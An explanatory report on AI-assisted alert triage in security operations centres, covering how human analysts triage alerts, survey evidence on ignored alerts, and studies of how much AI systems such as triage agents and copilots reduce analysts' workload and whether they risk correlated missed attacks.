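# AI triage in security operations and the risk of correlated blind spots

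## What is alert triage, and where does AI enter it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack and responds to them. It spends much of its time on alerts, which detection tools raise when activity matches a rule or looks unusual. Triage is the first decision on an alert, in which an analyst either closes it as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. Most centres receive more alerts than their staff can examine properly, and the great majority involve no attack. Researchers and software companies have therefore built AI systems that take over some of this work. Some only gather evidence for an analyst, while others close alerts themselves.

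### One alert, from rule to decision

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, reports a case from November 2025 at a university SOC where researchers worked as entry-level analysts. A computer on the campus network had exchanged encrypted traffic with an outside address, and the traffic matched a detection rule for a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The rule named the domain that the backdoor's operators were thought to use to send instructions to infected machines (command and control).

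At this point the tool has only matched a pattern. The alert joins a queue, usually in the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs and alerts from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. A first-tier analyst then claims the alert. At this university the first-tier analysts are students, who review the alert, collect some context, write up what they find and decide whether to close or escalate it. Second-tier analysts have wider access to internal systems and know the network better, and they take the cases that the first tier cannot settle. Many centres also have a third tier for forensics and for hunting intruders, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

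The SteamCleanup alert took five lookups:

1. The network logs, to confirm that the connection happened.
2. VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security engines. Of 95 engines, 17 flagged the domain. None flagged the numeric address behind it.
3. A second set of logs, in Microsoft's SIEM, because the alert gave only the address that the university shows to the outside world. These logs supplied the internal address.
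4. The records of the system that lends internal addresses to devices for a limited time, to find which device held that address at that moment.
5. The university's directory, to find the device's owner.

The evidence suggested that the computer was infected, and the report recommended isolating it and blocking the domain. An AI agent ran these searches, but first-tier analysts run the same ones by hand. Without AI, the researchers needed 9 to 18 minutes for each of eight other tickets. Little of that time goes on judgement. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a fourteen-month field study in a university SOC, found that analysts spend much of a shift copying values by hand between tools and waiting for results.

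### Why local knowledge decides the case

The lookups do not always show whether an alert is a real threat. The field study includes a recurring alert about Cloudflare tunnels, which let someone reach a machine inside a network without exposing it to the public internet. Developers use these tunnels for convenience, and at least one known hacking group has used them for command and control. The network traffic looks the same in both cases. The researchers' AI assistant labelled 40 of 108 tickets "uncertain", and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign, including 15 tunnel alerts. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on this network and that a student setting up a tunnel is unremarkable, but the assistant could not look this up with any of its tools.

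Nobody independently rechecked those fifteen closures, so "benign" here means that an analyst judged the alert benign. The analysts were probably right, but they would have closed the alert for the same reasons if one tunnel had belonged to an intruder.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* and heard much the same. One said that the decision "comes down to knowing your environment". This knowledge is often incomplete, even among people who sit in the same room. Another analyst recalled a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that the networking team, at the next desks, could not explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. Companies that run a SOC for clients find this harder still, because they see only the logs and network diagrams that each client agrees to share. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on automatic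 triage, treats missing local knowledge as the main obstacle for a general-purpose language model. It notes that such a model lacks information about the organisation's asset priorities, business context, habits in closing past alerts and tolerance for risk.

### The four outcomes, and two sorts of harmless alert

An alert either comes from an attack or does not, and triage either escalates it or closes it. That gives four outcomes.

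| | Triage escalates | Triage closes |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Attack caught | Miss |
| **No attack** | False positive: wasted investigation | Correct closure |

Two measures follow from the table. The miss rate is the share of attack alerts that triage closes. The escalated share is the share of all alerts that triage sends to a person. Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive, ten of them from attacks, and triage escalates 100 alerts, including eight of the ten. Its miss rate is 20% and its escalated share is 10%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a system that closed all 1,000 alerts would be right 99% of the time and would miss every attack. Neither measure means much alone, because a team can reduce its miss rate to zero by escalating everything.

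People also use "miss" for an attack that raised no alert. Triage can't catch these attacks, and the miss rate excludes them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a supercomputing centre whose network alerts failed to catch four of eleven successful attacks. Account holders noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest.

Practitioners use "false positive" for two kinds of alert. In the strict sense, a false positive is an alert raised because the detection rule was wrong. At the university SOC, a rule against database attacks fired because a web request contained the text "Reverse(1)", part of an image file's name. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly detected what it was written to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. Yang and colleagues found benign triggers from the centre's own vulnerability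 scans, from outside testers hired to probe its defences, and from partner projects that ran websites on its machines. Some internal scanners belonged to other departments that had never told the SOC about them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that practitioners who complain of "99% false positives" mostly mean benign triggers.

An engineer can often repair a faulty rule, but a rule that fires on benign triggers has to stay on because an attacker's scan would set it off in the same way, so somebody must judge each alert in context. The two cases can overlap. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data, and the SOC could not switch the alarm off.

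Some products record the difference. In Microsoft's SIEM, an analyst can close an incident as "benign positive, suspicious but expected" or as "false positive, incorrect alert logic". Microsoft Learn gives a penetration test as an example of the first. Triage agents tend to use only two verdicts, true positive and false positive.

Definitions of "attack" vary too. Yang and colleagues use "true attack" only for a successful compromise and count failed attempts separately. In the test set from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from an intruder scanning a web server for directories and weaknesses. The miss rate on that test set therefore can't be used to estimate how often a system misses successful compromises.

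### Why closing is the dangerous error

The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If a first-tier analyst escalates a harmless alert, a colleague corrects the mistake by spending time on the alert, finding nothing and closing it. If the analyst closes an alert that came from an attack, the process normally ends there. Tsegai and colleagues write that a closed alert may receive no review, and the attack then proceeds undetected.

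Escalating an alert does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2013, intruders stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed detection tool had raised an alert on the malware, and that a SOC in Bangalore had escalated the alert to a second SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Such caution was common because teams that saw many false alarms did not want software to disrupt the business in response to one.

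Many attacks raise more than one alert, which gives partial protection against wrongful closure. An intruder who took over a database server at the supercomputing centre in November 2021 set off 1,101 related alerts of five types. An analyst could have closed several of these and still caught the attack through another. But an insider who used the same centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency set off only one. The protection also depends on each alert being judged separately. If whoever closes the first alert would close the next thousand for the same reason, the extra alerts add little protection.

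### Three kinds of triage AI

The oldest of the three kinds is the trained classifier, a statistical model that learns from past alerts and the decisions analysts made on them. Banstola and colleagues describe two. AACT predicts which alerts analysts would have called benign and suppresses them. Microsoft's Copilot Guided Response learns from security data across the company's customers to classify alerts and suggest responses. A classifier works from a fixed set of features, so it cannot look up a missing fact, and it inherits any mistakes in the analysts' decisions.

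A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can instead read the alert or the item that prompted it and write a verdict with reasons. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent does this with emails that employees report as suspicious. It assesses each message and its apparent intent, then classifies the report as a real threat or a false positive, without a hand-written rule for each kind of message. However, an LLM that only reads the text will miss a deciding fact that lies outside it.

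The third kind is the triage agent, an LLM with tools that searches for evidence before giving a verdict. The SteamCleanup case shows the usual loop, in which the model chooses a search, reads the result and uses it to choose the next. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial agent that first screens the alert's details, then checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, works out which program started which, and plans further searches for missing information. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026.

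In that design, the agent stops if the initial screening rates an alert as low risk. It therefore has the least evidence on the alerts it dismisses earliest, and no later stage checks whether the rating was wrong.

### Three degrees of authority

How much authority the AI has to act on its verdict is separate from how it reaches that verdict. At the lowest level of authority, the AI only advises. The assistant in the university field study could run searches and draft a report, but its tools were read-only and it could not close a ticket. Analysts were free to reject its advice, and on 34 of the 108 tickets they deleted the action it had recommended and filed the report with no action.

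A system with somewhat more authority orders the queue, so that analysts see the highest-ranked alerts first. Every alert stays open, but when a centre receives more alerts than its analysts have time to investigate, those ranked lowest will be the ones left without a decision. A low rank can therefore have the same effect as closing an alert, even though nobody decided to close it. Such alerts count towards what Ndichu and colleagues define as the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes any decision.

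At the highest degree of automation, the AI closes alerts that no person has seen. When Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent judges an alert to be a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. It leaves alerts it judges malicious open for an analyst. The agent records its reasons, so an analyst could review a closed alert later, but the workflow does not require this. Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the agent from phishing reports to certain identity and cloud alerts. Google lets customers choose whether the AI closes alerts. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* gives an example workflow that automatically closes "false positives" with high confidence and sends those with low or medium confidence to an analyst.

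A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) suggests that a triage model's degree of authority affects how many attacks a SOC contains, even when the model stays the same. The simulation used one model's verdicts on 73 attack cases and varied only how they were acted on. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated SOC contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts on its own, reviews fell to 6 a day and the median delay to 8.9 minutes, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks because the model closed some attack alerts and no person reviewed them. The test covers one model over a two-day run and assumes a delay for human review, so the figures will not carry over to a working SOC.

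Human analysts also mistakenly close alerts about real attacks, but they differ in knowledge and experience, so one might escalate an alert that another would close. A model tends to classify similar alerts in similar ways on every shift, and many organisations may run the same product. An AI that halves the work may therefore also miss the same attacks everywhere it is used. Whether that happens in practice, and whether the hours saved are worth the risk, depends first on how well people triage alerts without AI.

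## How well do security teams triage alerts without AI?

Analysts seem to reach the right verdict on most of the alerts they examine, but they leave many unexamined. No published study appears to give a miss rate for human triage in a working SOC, so the baseline for comparing AI has to come from less direct evidence.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. Twelve SOC staff judged real alerts from their own centre and explained each decision, and 83% of the decisions were correct. The errors include both harmless alerts that staff escalated and attacks that they closed, so the figure can't be converted into a miss rate. The sample is also small, and analysts who must explain every decision may take more care than they would during a normal shift.

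### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues asked 20 SOC practitioners to rate ten statements on a five-point scale. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. The practitioners were much less certain about missed attacks. Five agreed that their tools often fail to detect attacks, six disagreed and nine were neutral. This is unsurprising, because an analyst sees every false alarm but learns of a missed attack only if somebody finds it later.

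The interviews lasted about an hour each. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme and kept interviewing until they learned nothing new. Five of the seven SOCs belonged to companies that monitor clients' networks, and five were in the UK. The study is good evidence of how analysts reason, but because the researchers recruited through senior managers instead of sampling at random, it is weak evidence of how common any problem is.

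The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey respondents' figures varied widely, with one finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated and another in 50 of every 200. Most of the alerts that practitioners call false are benign triggers, and one engineer said that customers use "false positive" for any alert about activity they already know of. The 99% is best read as an estimate of how often investigating an alert finds no threat, not as an error rate for the detection tools.

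Employers also influence how readily analysts escalate. Companies that monitor clients' networks can face fines or look incompetent if they stay silent about an attack, and the same engineer said that most analysts are "afraid not to raise them to the customer". Other SOCs assess analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards closing them quickly. The same person might have a low miss rate and a high escalated share in one job, and the reverse in another. A claim that an AI system "matches human analysts" means little unless readers know which analysts it was compared with and what incentives they had.

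### What one centre's logs contain

Yang and colleagues had 115.6 million network alerts from the supercomputing centre, covering most of the period from April 2018 to July 2022. With help from the centre's analysts, they sorted the last 14.4 million, from December 2020 onwards, by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.95 million | 27.4% |
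| Benign triggers | 7.06 million | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3.42 million | 23.7% |

The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from only three attacks, and the database intrusion set off 1,101 of them. The other two attacks set off 13, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts. The base rate of 0.01% therefore depends heavily on how many alerts one intrusion set off.

Such a low base rate makes triage difficult even for someone who rarely makes a mistake. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the share of attack alerts that triage escalates and *f* the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. The share of escalated alerts that come from attacks is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If the base rate is 0.01% and triage escalates every attack alert but only 1% of harmless ones, about 99 of every 100 escalated alerts will be harmless. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem about two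 decades ago, and they regard it as a main cause of alert fatigue.

The supercomputing centre had nine SOC staff. An automatic system with fixed rules dealt with 44.9% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the addresses behind them. That left about 13,764 alerts a day, or roughly 1,500 per staff member, so the staff can't have investigated most of them individually.

Even so, network alerts led the staff to seven of the eleven successful attacks known from 2018 to 2022. The database intruder set off the first alert at 03:44, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until 07:11. In the centre's record of attacks since 2002, staff found about two thirds on the day they began. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning and were most common on Mondays, although more attacks started outside working hours than within them. The centre is staffed around the clock, but fewer people work at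 night, so there is clearly room to improve on human triage at those hours.

The SOC found all seven of the attacks that raised a relevant network alert, but this doesn't establish a miss rate of zero, because the list contains only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3.4 million unexplained alerts could include attacks that the team missed.

Better detection rules can also reduce the work without any AI. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules at a SOC, found that rules create significantly more unnecessary work when they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that look for a general sign of malicious behaviour also add work, though engineers write them that way to catch more attacks. The SOC reduced its workload while maintaining coverage by applying better design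 principles. A SOC that adds AI to badly written rules may credit the AI with a reduction in work that an engineer could have achieved by rewriting the rules.

### How many alerts do teams ignore?

Claims about ignored alerts usually come from surveys, most of them paid for by companies that sell a remedy. Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America, and CIO Dive reports the results. Vectra AI (2026), which sells threat detection, surveyed 1,450 people, and Techzine reports the alert figures. Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, has published two surveys, which its marketing director describes in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025) and *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026).

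| Sponsor and year | Respondents | Alerts a day | Alerts not investigated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crogl, 2026 | 649 | 4,330 (mean) | 63% |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | nearly 300 | 960 (mean) | 40% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 | about 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 28% (mean), 22% (median) |

The SANS Institute, a training organisation, runs a longer-standing annual survey, which vendors including Elastic and Horizon3.ai distribute. According to a SANS Institute web page, the 2025 edition found that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In the 2026 edition, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the metric SOCs report most often is the number of incidents handled, which 70% of respondents use. Crowley objects that this count measures how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats.

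Commercial interest may raise the estimates of ignored alerts, but the surveys would differ even without it. A few very large organisations can raise the mean far above what most teams experience, as the gap between Prophet's median and mean shows. Respondents may also be counting different things. Experts who advised Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished the alerts that individual tools produce from the smaller number that a SIEM raises after combining them.

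"Investigate" is an even looser term, and respondents to the Ponemon and Prophet surveys can't mean the same thing by it. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in the Ponemon survey has seven people managing its alerts. If they investigate 37% of 4,330 daily alerts, each person handles about 229 a day, or one about every two minutes in an eight-hour shift with no other duties. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, seven people would complete about 45 a day.

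The fall from 40% to 28% in Prophet's surveys is also not good evidence of improvement, since the two samples differ. The figures also leave out alerts that disabled detection rules would have raised. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. A team that switches off a rule will report fewer ignored alerts but see less of what happens on its network.

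None of these surveys can supply a miss rate. The closest figure is Prophet's finding that 60% of respondents had ignored an alert that later proved "material", meaning that it risked exposing customer data, causing downtime or disrupting the business. This is a share of respondents, so it is a poor guide to the share of attack alerts that teams miss. A team that receives 100 alerts a day and leaves 22% uninvestigated ignores about 8,000 a year, and its respondent would answer "yes" if just one of them proved material. Calculating a miss rate would also require the total number of attack alerts that the team received, including those it never recognised as attacks.

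Survey answers can also be unreliable in simpler ways, such as when respondents contradict themselves. Prophet asked teams about threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. Of the teams that said they never hunt, 8% also said that hunting had found malicious activity their detection tools missed.

Intezer, another seller of AI triage, analysed 25 million customer alerts instead of using a questionnaire. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts labelled low-severity or informational, which many teams never open. It equates this to about 50 ignored threats a year for an organisation with 450,000 alerts. If those 50 are 1% of the total, the organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or one for every 90 alerts. At the supercomputing centre, about one alert in 13,000 came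 from a successful attack, so Intezer is evidently counting much more than successful attacks. It also uses its own product to determine which alerts were real. The data still support the narrower point that a low-severity label does not make an alert safe to ignore.

### Does fatigue make analysts miss attacks?

Many papers on AI triage start from the claim that tired analysts dismiss real attacks, which is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Ndichu and colleagues define the effect as the fall in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some later time. To measure it, a SOC would have to mix alerts with known answers into the queue throughout the shift. Instead of such a measurement, they cite practitioners' reports and the perceptions of analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. They also describe how analysts cope with too many alerts, for example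 by suppressing whole categories or skimming by severity. These habits could cause misses even in a well-rested team.

Laboratory experiments offer better evidence on a related question, whether people are worse at detecting attacks when attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews several such experiments. In one, people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the proportion of malicious emails fell. In another, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on simulated alerts that were 52% real threats and another on alerts that were 12% real threats. Both groups then judged a set that was 32% real threats. The group trained with more threats detected more of the threats in this set and raised fewer false alarms.

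The 2023 paper's own experiment partly conflicts with this. One group judged alerts of which 50% were false, and another judged alerts of which 86% were false. The group with more false alerts worked more slowly and a smaller share of its "attack" verdicts were right, but the share of real attacks caught did not differ significantly between the groups. The drop in correct "attack" verdicts is partly arithmetic, because the formula above gives a lower share when a smaller share of alerts are real attacks, even if people judge just as well.

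Real attacks made up at least a tenth of the alerts in both alert experiments, so it is not safe to extrapolate the results to a rate of one in 10,000. The experiments also varied how rare attacks were, but not how tired participants were. This matters for the remedy because shorter shifts might help a tired analyst but would not help one who has learnt from years of harmless alerts to expect the next one to be harmless.

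Experience also has benefits. The same paper cites Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, who found in a simulation that knowledge of the specific network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. SOCs lose some of that knowledge whenever staff leave, and the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that the most common tenure is three to five years.

### Attacks that raise no alert

In the four attacks that the supercomputing centre's network alerts missed, the intruders mostly did little that would stand out on a network. They stole small amounts of data, such as credentials and meeting notes, or sent a few phishing emails. Logging in with a stolen account did not look odd either, because the centre's legitimate users connect from all over the world. One intruder installed software to mine cryptocurrency, and the SOC then wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught the insider who was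 mining on the centre's machines. A team can close such a gap only after somebody has found the attack by other means.

Most SOCs have several such means. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts, which come from security software on individual computers, trigger a response from their team. The figure was 77% for reports from users and 63% for threat hunting. How much an additional product helps depends on whether it detects what the others miss, and a team can't tell that from the number of products it has. Most of the engines on VirusTotal did not flag the SteamCleanup domain, so a team could have consulted dozens of them without seeing a warning.

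Endpoint security software sometimes detects a threat and wrongly marks it as "mitigated", and an analyst who trusts that label will close the alert. Intezer found malicious code still active on 1.6% of the endpoints it scanned, even though the software had marked the threat as mitigated.

Teams also create gaps when they add exceptions to noisy rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in repositories of detection rules. Each exception may be sensible at the time, but organisations that copy rules from the same repository can copy its exceptions too. An attack that fits one of those exceptions would then raise no alert at any of these organisations.

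### The 3CX alerts

In the 3CX compromise of March 2023, people doubted a detection tool's correct alerts. 3CX makes phone software that hundreds of thousands of businesses use. Attackers got malicious code into its desktop app, which 3CX distributed to customers with its own valid digital signature. From 22 March, endpoint software from the security company SentinelOne began to flag the app as malicious. Several customers asked on 3CX's support forum whether this was a false positive, and 3CX's staff referred them to SentinelOne. 3CX's chief executive later said that the company had checked the app on VirusTotal and no engine there had flagged it. On 29 March another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported an attack, and 3CX confirmed the compromise the next day.

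The doubts were reasonable because the program came from a known supplier and carried a valid signature, and phone software often sets off false alarms. Many customers had the same alert, which seemed reassuring because a faulty detection rule would produce that pattern. An attack through a supplier would also produce it, because every customer installs the same malicious update.

It is not known how many teams closed the alert. Those that did made correlated mistakes, because they relied on the same supplier's reputation, read the same forum and could check the same database. A second analyst or a second SOC repeating those checks would probably have reached the same verdict. Differences between analysts offer little protection when they all consult the same sources. Human triage therefore has correlated misses too, and a fair test of AI would measure whether it adds to them.

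## Does AI triage reduce the workload?

AI reduces the number of alerts that people review if it is allowed to close alerts itself. It probably also reduces the time people spend on each remaining alert. There is much less evidence that analysts work fewer hours in total, because the main studies timed individual alerts or incidents and did not record how long whole teams worked.

These three measures can change independently. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, each takes 12 minutes to investigate, and the staff have 80 hours between them. They investigate 400 alerts and leave 600. If an AI assistant cuts the time per alert to 8 minutes, they investigate 600 and leave 400, but still work 80 hours. If an AI instead closes 700 alerts itself, the staff can investigate the other 300 in 60 hours, at 12 minutes each. That frees 20 hours, but people now investigate 300 alerts instead of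 400.

### Minutes per alert

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports the largest savings in a controlled comparison. The alliance, an industry association, had analysts investigate two simulated scenarios with or without Dropzone's AI platform. Analysts who had the platform finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The comparison covers only one product, whose maker benefits from a good result, and two scenarios can't represent a normal queue. The evidence in a test scenario usually contains the answer, whereas the university's tunnel alerts required local knowledge that no tool contained.

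Microsoft has studied its own assistant, Security Copilot, in the laboratory and in working SOCs. Copilot summarises incidents (groups of related alerts), suggests responses and writes log searches, but the analyst still decides what to do. In the laboratory trial, people with the assistant finished security tasks in 23% less time. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, then looked for a similar effect in live operations. They compared 89 organisations that had started using Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, across 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024. They measured the time from when an analyst opened each incident to when somebody marked it resolved, and compared how that time changed in the two groups so that any general change in the difficulty of incidents would cancel out.

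The researchers found no significant difference in resolution times in the first two months after adoption. From the third month, resolution times at the organisations with Copilot were 30% lower than expected from the comparison. The p-value was 0.0487, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 23–34%, several of which were not significant at that threshold.

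An effect of roughly this size is plausible, but Bono and his co-authors acknowledge that Copilot may not have caused it. An organisation whose security budget has grown might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. The organisations that expect to benefit most are also the most likely to buy it. Resolution time is also a poor measure of effort, because it includes time when nobody is working on the incident, such as an analyst's lunch break. The data are from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then.

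Banstola and colleagues timed individual tickets in their field study at the university SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as first-tier analysts for 14 months and built an AI assistant based on the work they saw. For the last four months, they let experienced colleagues use it on whichever tickets they chose. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those.

Analysts found the assistant's drafts useful. In 98 of the 108 cases (91%), the analyst's closing report reused text from the draft, and in 35 of these the analyst kept the text word for word. Analysts who reused the text did not always accept the verdict, which they changed much more often. The study recorded the time from when an analyst loaded a ticket into the assistant to when the analyst closed it. It had no record of times for tickets worked by hand, so the researchers asked analysts to estimate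 them.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with AI (minutes) | Analyst's estimate without AI (minutes) | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10–20 | Half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15, up to 60 if unfamiliar | 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

Banstola and colleagues estimate from these figures a saving of 30–50% for the heaviest users. The estimate is reasonable for A2 and A3. For A5, the recorded times suggest a saving only if most of that analyst's tickets were complex, so the estimate relies on A5's own impression.

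The recorded times include interruptions, so analysts spent less time working on each ticket than the table shows, and the true saving could be larger. But analysts may have chosen tickets that suited the assistant, and the people who judged its success had also built it. Researchers needed 9 to 18 minutes for the tickets they timed without AI. A3's median is below that range, A2's is near the bottom of it and A5's is above it.

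The assistant ran on fairly small models on a single machine inside the SOC, and A3 complained that it could be slow to produce a report. A faster or more capable model might save more time. However, Google's average of 60 seconds per investigation is only the software's running time. An estimate of the time saved must also account for the time an analyst spends reading the result and deciding whether to believe it.

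### Alerts that reach a person

At the university, every ticket still went to an analyst because the assistant could only advise. Larger savings are possible when the AI closes alerts. The most careful evidence comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), which recruited 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and the trial randomly assigned how the analyst saw them.

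| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Shown |

The blind group did not know that an AI had ordered its emails, so comparing it with the aware group separates the benefit of sorting from the benefit of seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

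The emails came from a pool of 93, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so to see how analysts would handle errors, Bono reversed its verdict on some emails and attached a plausible reason for the wrong answer. Each set of 25 contained one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

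Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that 12% of emails are malicious, as in the set of 93, and that the agent makes no mistakes. It falls to 3.1 in Bono's pessimistic case, in which 20% of emails are malicious, a fifth of the agent's "malicious" verdicts are wrong and the agent misses a fifth of the malicious emails.

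These figures depend on a simulation. Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, but the aware group in the trial reviewed all 25 emails. Bono simulated the closures afterwards by counting only the analysts' time and answers on emails that the agent had called malicious, and using the agent's verdicts for the rest. He estimates that the automatic closures produced 83% of the gain in both cases, and that seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons produced the other 17%.

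Arithmetic shows why the closure rule matters so much. In the set of 93, someone without the agent has to open between eight and nine emails to find each malicious one, compared with one for someone who sees only the emails that a perfect agent has flagged. The gain is therefore largest where malicious emails are rarest, and falls to between 2.0 and 2.6 times if 30% of emails are malicious.

When analysts reviewed every email, the agent did not clearly save time. The aware group averaged 50.5 seconds per email and the control group 56.9, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.47). The aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email, which may be a better use of an analyst's time but does not reduce the workload.

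The trial's main measure also leaves out the share of malicious emails that the agent fails to flag. With the agent, the number of malicious emails found per minute is *pa* / *t*, where *p* is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, *a* is the share of those that the analyst recognises, and *t* is the average time the analyst spends on a flagged email. An agent that flagged only the most obvious phishing emails and closed everything else would therefore score very well. Bono reports accuracy separately, but the 6.5 and 3.1 figures don't show that the agent catches more attacks.

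Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. Random assignment protects the comparison between groups from that commercial interest, but the company still chose the task and the measure. Phishing emails are also convenient for such a trial because analysts had all the evidence on each email in one folder and did not have to search several systems or work out who owned a device.

There is less evidence for other kinds of alert. AIDA, a triage agent from Tsegai and colleagues, escalated 18.4% of alerts for human review on the benchmark they built. A benchmark's builders choose its mix of attacks and harmless alerts, and a real queue with a different mix would give a different share. Wei (2025) notes in *CORTEX* that the classifier AACT has also reduced workloads by closing benign alerts automatically.

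AI can greatly reduce the number of alerts that people see, but the reduction is useful only if very few of the alerts it closes are real attacks.

### Do analysts work fewer hours?

A SOC that saves time on each alert will reduce its hours only if it has no other alerts waiting, and few SOCs are in that position. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every alert. Dropzone has an interest in reporting a large backlog, but other surveys also suggest that most SOCs have one.

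Teams with a backlog will probably spend the time they save on alerts they used to ignore, or on investigating each alert more thoroughly. Analyst A2 at the university said the assistant "makes time for going more in depth on the ticket". Student analysts there work 10 to 20 hours a week, and finishing a ticket sooner does not by itself shorten a shift. Better coverage may be worth more to a SOC than shorter hours, but it would not justify employing fewer analysts.

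Surveys about AI's benefits mostly ask whether it helps, not how it affects working hours. Rapid7, which sells security software and services, commissioned the research firm Omdia to survey 500 security professionals. Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026) reports that 97% had seen positive outcomes from AI, 98% said it reduces alert fatigue, and 95% said it helps with staff shortages.

A survey for SOC-CMM, a model for assessing how mature a SOC is, looks much less encouraging. It covered roughly 200 SOCs between late January and mid-March 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% good value, and the other 71% some value or none.

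The two surveys may not conflict, because someone who gets "some value" from AI could truthfully report a positive outcome. The SOC-CMM figures are more informative because they distinguish a small benefit from a large one. However, the 71% includes both SOCs that gained a little and SOCs that gained nothing, so it doesn't show that AI failed in most of them.

Conifers, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, contributed the article about the SOC-CMM survey. The company blames the disappointing results on separate AI tools that do not share information, the problem its platform is meant to solve. The survey offers some support for a simpler explanation, that general-purpose products fit local work badly. About 65% of the SOCs surveyed use AI products without customising them, and these SOCs reported the least value.

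The university study is consistent with this. When analysts wrote their own instructions for the assistant, they typically kept 98% of its draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. These analysts may have been the most enthusiastic, so the instructions might not explain the whole difference.

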